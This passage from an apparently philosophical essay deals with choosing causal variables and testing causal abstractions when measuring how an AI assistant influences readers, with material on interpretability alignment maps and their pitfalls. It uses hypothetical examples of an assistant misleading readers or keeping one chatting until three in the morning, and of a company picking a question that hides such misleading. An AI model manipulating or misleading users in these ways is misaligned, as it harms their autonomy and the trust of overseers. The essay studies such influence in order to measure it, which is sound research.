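2. With the mental state, in other similar circumstances, the person would perform it.

List's example is raising his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. The intention meets both conditions. The exact pattern of activity in his brain does not meet the first, because with a slightly different pattern he could still have had the same intention and raised his arm. Neural states like this are too fine-grained to explain the action well. He adds that giving people information and motivations usually influences their behaviour more effectively than trying to change their brain activity directly.

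For a reader who wants less traffic, the belief that the charge works also meets both conditions. The argument seems to rule out only very detailed neural descriptions, since a coarser neural variable that covered every pattern associated with the belief would do just as well. But we would need to know what the reader believes to work out which patterns to include. This is a practical reason to describe the belief directly, though it doesn't make the neural description wrong.

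The best level may also change with the case. List accepts that a biological description may be right for some medical interventions. If an assistant keeps a reader chatting until three in the morning, her tiredness may explain her signature better than her beliefs do.

### Choosing a model for a purpose

Both proportionality and List's conditions depend on which effect we want to explain. McDonald argues more generally in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a causal model is apt only relative to an interpretation of its variables, a particular situation and a purpose. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* also accepts that a variable can suit one study but not another.

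This doesn't make verdicts about influence arbitrary, because McDonald also requires accuracy, which means that the equations must describe relations that really hold. As in the first section, a message can change a reader's belief without changing whether she signs, and both findings are then matters of fact.

Choosing variables is harder when people ask the same question but disagree about what could have happened. In one of McDonald's examples, a lever sends a train down the left or the right track, and the train reaches the station either way. If there could only have been one train, the two tracks couldn't both have been occupied, so they belong in a single variable, and pulling the lever isn't a cause of the arrival. If the number of trains could have been different, each track needs its own variable, and pulling the lever is a cause.

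Similarly, suppose a reader checks the news once every morning, using either the assistant or a newspaper, and both mention the petition. Today she used the assistant. In a model with one variable for her source, the assistant didn't cause her to hear about the petition, because without it she would have read about the petition in the newspaper. If each source has its own variable, the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause lets us hold fixed that she didn't get the news from the newspaper. Without the assistant, she would then have heard no news, so the assistant is a cause. To choose between the models, we have to decide whether a morning with no news was a real possibility for her.

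Some philosophers require models to include only "serious" possibilities. Without such a rule, we might have to say that someone's plants died because the Queen didn't water them. An assistant also leaves out countless things, but its failure to mention the cost of the charge seems to matter in a way that a weather app's failure to mention it does not. McDonald points out that if our interests or norms determine which possibilities are serious, then actual causation partly depends on us. She adds that one can accept this and still think that the underlying causal structure does not depend on us.

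Total effects need less of this judgement, because they compare two stated actions of the AI. But a company can still mislead people by choosing a convenient question. For example, if people complain that its assistant misled them, the company could report that the assistant didn't change how many people signed. So it is better to agree on the question before building the model.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as an intervention

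Testing whether models predict interventions correctly may not settle these disputes over which variables to use. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that such a test can be uninformative. The paper studies models whose variables are calculated from more detailed data, as a trust score is calculated from survey answers.

They begin with a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia, retold here with attention and belief as the variables. Sofia is sure that attention affects belief and not the reverse, so she predicts that if Omar sets readers' belief to some value, their attention will stay the same. Omar tries something that gives belief this value, but attention changes too. Sofia says he must have intervened on attention as well and asks him to try again. He eventually finds an action that changes belief but not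 attention, and she says this confirms her model.

It doesn't, because she would have rejected any action with a different result. A colleague who thought that belief affects attention could have accepted the same successful action as an intervention on both. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we identify interventions by whether their results match the model, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the observational data.

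They also consider four requirements that one might reasonably place on how real actions correspond to interventions in a model, and prove that no correspondence can meet all four without this circularity. They then analyse five ways of avoiding the circularity, each of which has to give up at least one requirement.

The result is relevant to the fat-handed interventions in the seventh section. If a traffic forecast changes both belief and attention, it may be fat-handed and affect both directly, or it may change belief, which then affects attention. A researcher who decides between these after seeing the results can always choose the explanation that fits her model. If she says beforehand that showing the forecast counts as an intervention on belief alone, a change in attention is evidence against her model and that assumption taken together.

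Tests can help choose between sets of variables, but only together with assumptions about which actions set those variables. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful sciences often make such assumptions implicitly, through experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions.

### Testing the measures on simulated systems

Even once the interventions are agreed, we need a way to measure how well a coarse model fits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty candidate measures on ten simulated systems. Some systems had discrete states and others continuous ones, and they included both static systems and ones that change over time. Each had a high-level explanation that researchers generally accept as correct. The team then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two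 no longer matched, and checked whether each measure detected the mismatch.

The measures fell into four broad families:

| What the measure checks | Could it reliably detect bad explanations? |
|---|---|
| Whether the explanation reproduces the system's normal outputs | No |
| Whether its outputs respond to inputs in the same way | No |
| Whether its variables capture the information inside the system | No |
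| Whether it predicts the effects of interventions | Only with a test of the variables it leaves out |

The first family fails because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Interventions can distinguish these mechanisms, but an explanation may still leave out something important. The successful measures therefore also included interventions on the omitted variables, to check whether they had any effect.

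Méloux and colleagues' own measure is the **Causal Abstraction Error**. Like the error measures in the third section, it compares the results of fine and coarse interventions, but it also intervenes on the omitted variables. It passed every test on all ten systems, and its value could settle with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

Suppose a model of why people sign a petition leaves out attention. To test whether that omission matters, we would increase the attention readers pay to the benefits while holding the message, belief and preference fixed. If more of them sign, perhaps because attentive readers remember the petition, the model has left out a cause of signing.

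This test is stricter than some uses require. It would count against a model that includes only the message and the signature, because changing a reader's belief from outside would alter whether she signs. Yet that model can still give the correct total effect of switching messages. The test is therefore more useful for explaining how readers come to sign than for just comparing the two messages.

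The study is also limited because the researchers knew the correct explanations, wrote the abstraction maps by hand, and designed both the tests and the measure that did best. Nobody has a complete model of a reader to run in this way. Even full access to a system may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a fully observable microprocessor and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties.

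### Letting the best fit choose the variables

If we can measure fit, a computer could search for the variables that fit best. Researchers already do something like this with neural networks. They start with a simple algorithm and look for an **alignment map**, a reversible function that redescribes the network's internal activity as a new set of variables. Some of these should behave like the algorithm's variables.

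To check whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the value of one variable from the first run into the second. The score is the share of trials in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm can fit any network perfectly on these swaps. The proof makes five assumptions:

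1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for common networks, although the second and third can fail. Because each input produces a distinct internal state, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, identifying which inputs a swap involves and putting the network into a state that produces the required answer. They accept that one can see this as a form of overfitting.

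A crude equivalent in the petition example would be to define "belief that the charge works" as any brain state that leads the reader to sign. Belief would then predict signing perfectly, and producing the belief would always lead her to sign, whatever she thought about traffic.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one, a small network had to say whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex maps, the researchers scored over 80% on networks with random, untrained settings.

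In the other, language models from the Pythia family completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The right answer is the recipient's name. Only the larger models learned the task, but the researchers found near-perfect alignments even for untrained models of every size. With linear maps, which can only stretch, rotate and mix the network's values in fixed proportions, the score was close to perfect only after the model was fully trained.

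### Restricting the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even a contorted map shows us how to control the network, because setting the high-level variable has the predicted result. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But such a map usually can't explain how the network will behave in new situations.

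Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way. If she has learned a general method, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided that she can tell the arrows apart. If we can only describe her success with a table of the cases she has seen, we have no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows. They therefore want to restrict maps by how well the maps predict new behaviour, and expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the purpose.

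Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. But their maps had done well on new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, so a weak test of generalisation may not rule out a bad map.

Another option is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think a network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

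*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose one pattern in a language model's activity differs between sentences about men and women but has no effect on the verb. A separate pattern determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two patterns into one variable. Swapping that variable's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman may then change "is" to "are", wrongly suggesting that gender determines the model's verbs. The paper reports such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

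The same thing could happen with a questionnaire. Suppose drivers and cyclists rate the assistant's tone differently, but tone has no effect on signing. Enthusiasm for the charge affects signing but is the same in both groups. A score that adds tone and enthusiasm will differ between the groups, and raising it by making people more enthusiastic will lead more of them to sign. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that whatever separates drivers from cyclists also makes people sign.

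### Mental states and brains

The theorem concerns artificial networks, whose internal values researchers can read and set exactly. Nobody can do this with a brain, and the brain may not keep enough information to identify everything a person has seen. So the theorem doesn't prove that every psychological model fits every brain.

The worry is older than today's neural networks. Geiger and colleagues trace it to philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if the definition is loose enough, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Neuroscientists also disagree about which maps to allow: many use linear maps, but some think these are too permissive and others think they are too restrictive.

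Our ordinary idea of belief rules out some contorted definitions. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for a state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A state defined as "any brain state that leads her to sign" need not carry information about traffic, and if it isn't about traffic, it can't be wrong about traffic. A real belief that the charge would work can meet all three conditions. But the conditions don't determine whether to give that belief two values or four.

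A flexible system that infers mental states from clicks could overfit, much as a complicated alignment map can. It might produce a "preference" variable that fits a platform's records but has little to do with what people want. A sensible check is whether the variable still predicts their choices on new topics and after new kinds of message.

### Which states to protect

A variable can be useful for prediction without being morally important, and vice versa. Farquhar and colleagues treat the choice of "delicate" states as an ethical decision. They protected users' preferences but not their loyalty. Someone more worried about compulsive use might protect loyalty too, and measuring clicks could not show which choice was right.

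We can't use proportionality to choose the variables and level. If signing is the effect of interest, a false belief that never changes whether the reader signs is irrelevant detail by that criterion. But if we think the assistant shouldn't mislead her, the model needs a variable for that belief.

A model can start from moral ideas without using them as variables. Once we decide that the assistant shouldn't mislead people, the causal criteria can help us represent this, for example with one variable for what the reader believes about traffic and another for the actual traffic. So even if moral ideas such as autonomy are too vague to be variables, a model that starts from them may still be testable.

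Sometimes we won't find a variable that isolates what we want to protect, and we may have to protect a broader state instead. If we protect belief and preference together, for example, the assistant gets no credit for informing readers. Whether protecting preferences justifies this is again an ethical question.

### Reporting more than one model

These answers may still leave several defensible models, in which case one could report the result from each. This suggestion is an inference from the work above, none of which proposes it.

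How much of the one-sided message's effect on signing came through changes in preference depends on which beliefs we hold fixed. In the first section, we held readers' beliefs as they would have been after the neutral message, and the change in preference added 4 percentage points. With the beliefs readers would have had after the one-sided message, it adds 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7 points. Unless one comparison fits the question better, a fair report would give both figures.

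A model without a preference variable doesn't belong in this report, because it can't represent the influence we are asking about. It would put the effect through preference at zero. Conflicting results also aren't always equally good. If a message affects belief measured in four classes but not belief measured as "for or against", the zero effect on the coarser measure doesn't cast doubt on the finer result, for the reason given in the fourth section.

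An analyst could abuse this approach by adding a poor model to make a harmful influence look uncertain, or by leaving out a good one. To make that harder, she should state the question, the reference action and the rules for including models before seeing the results. A range such as 4 to 7 points shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model. Readers should not mistake it for a confidence interval, because it doesn't include the additional uncertainty from having a limited number of participants.
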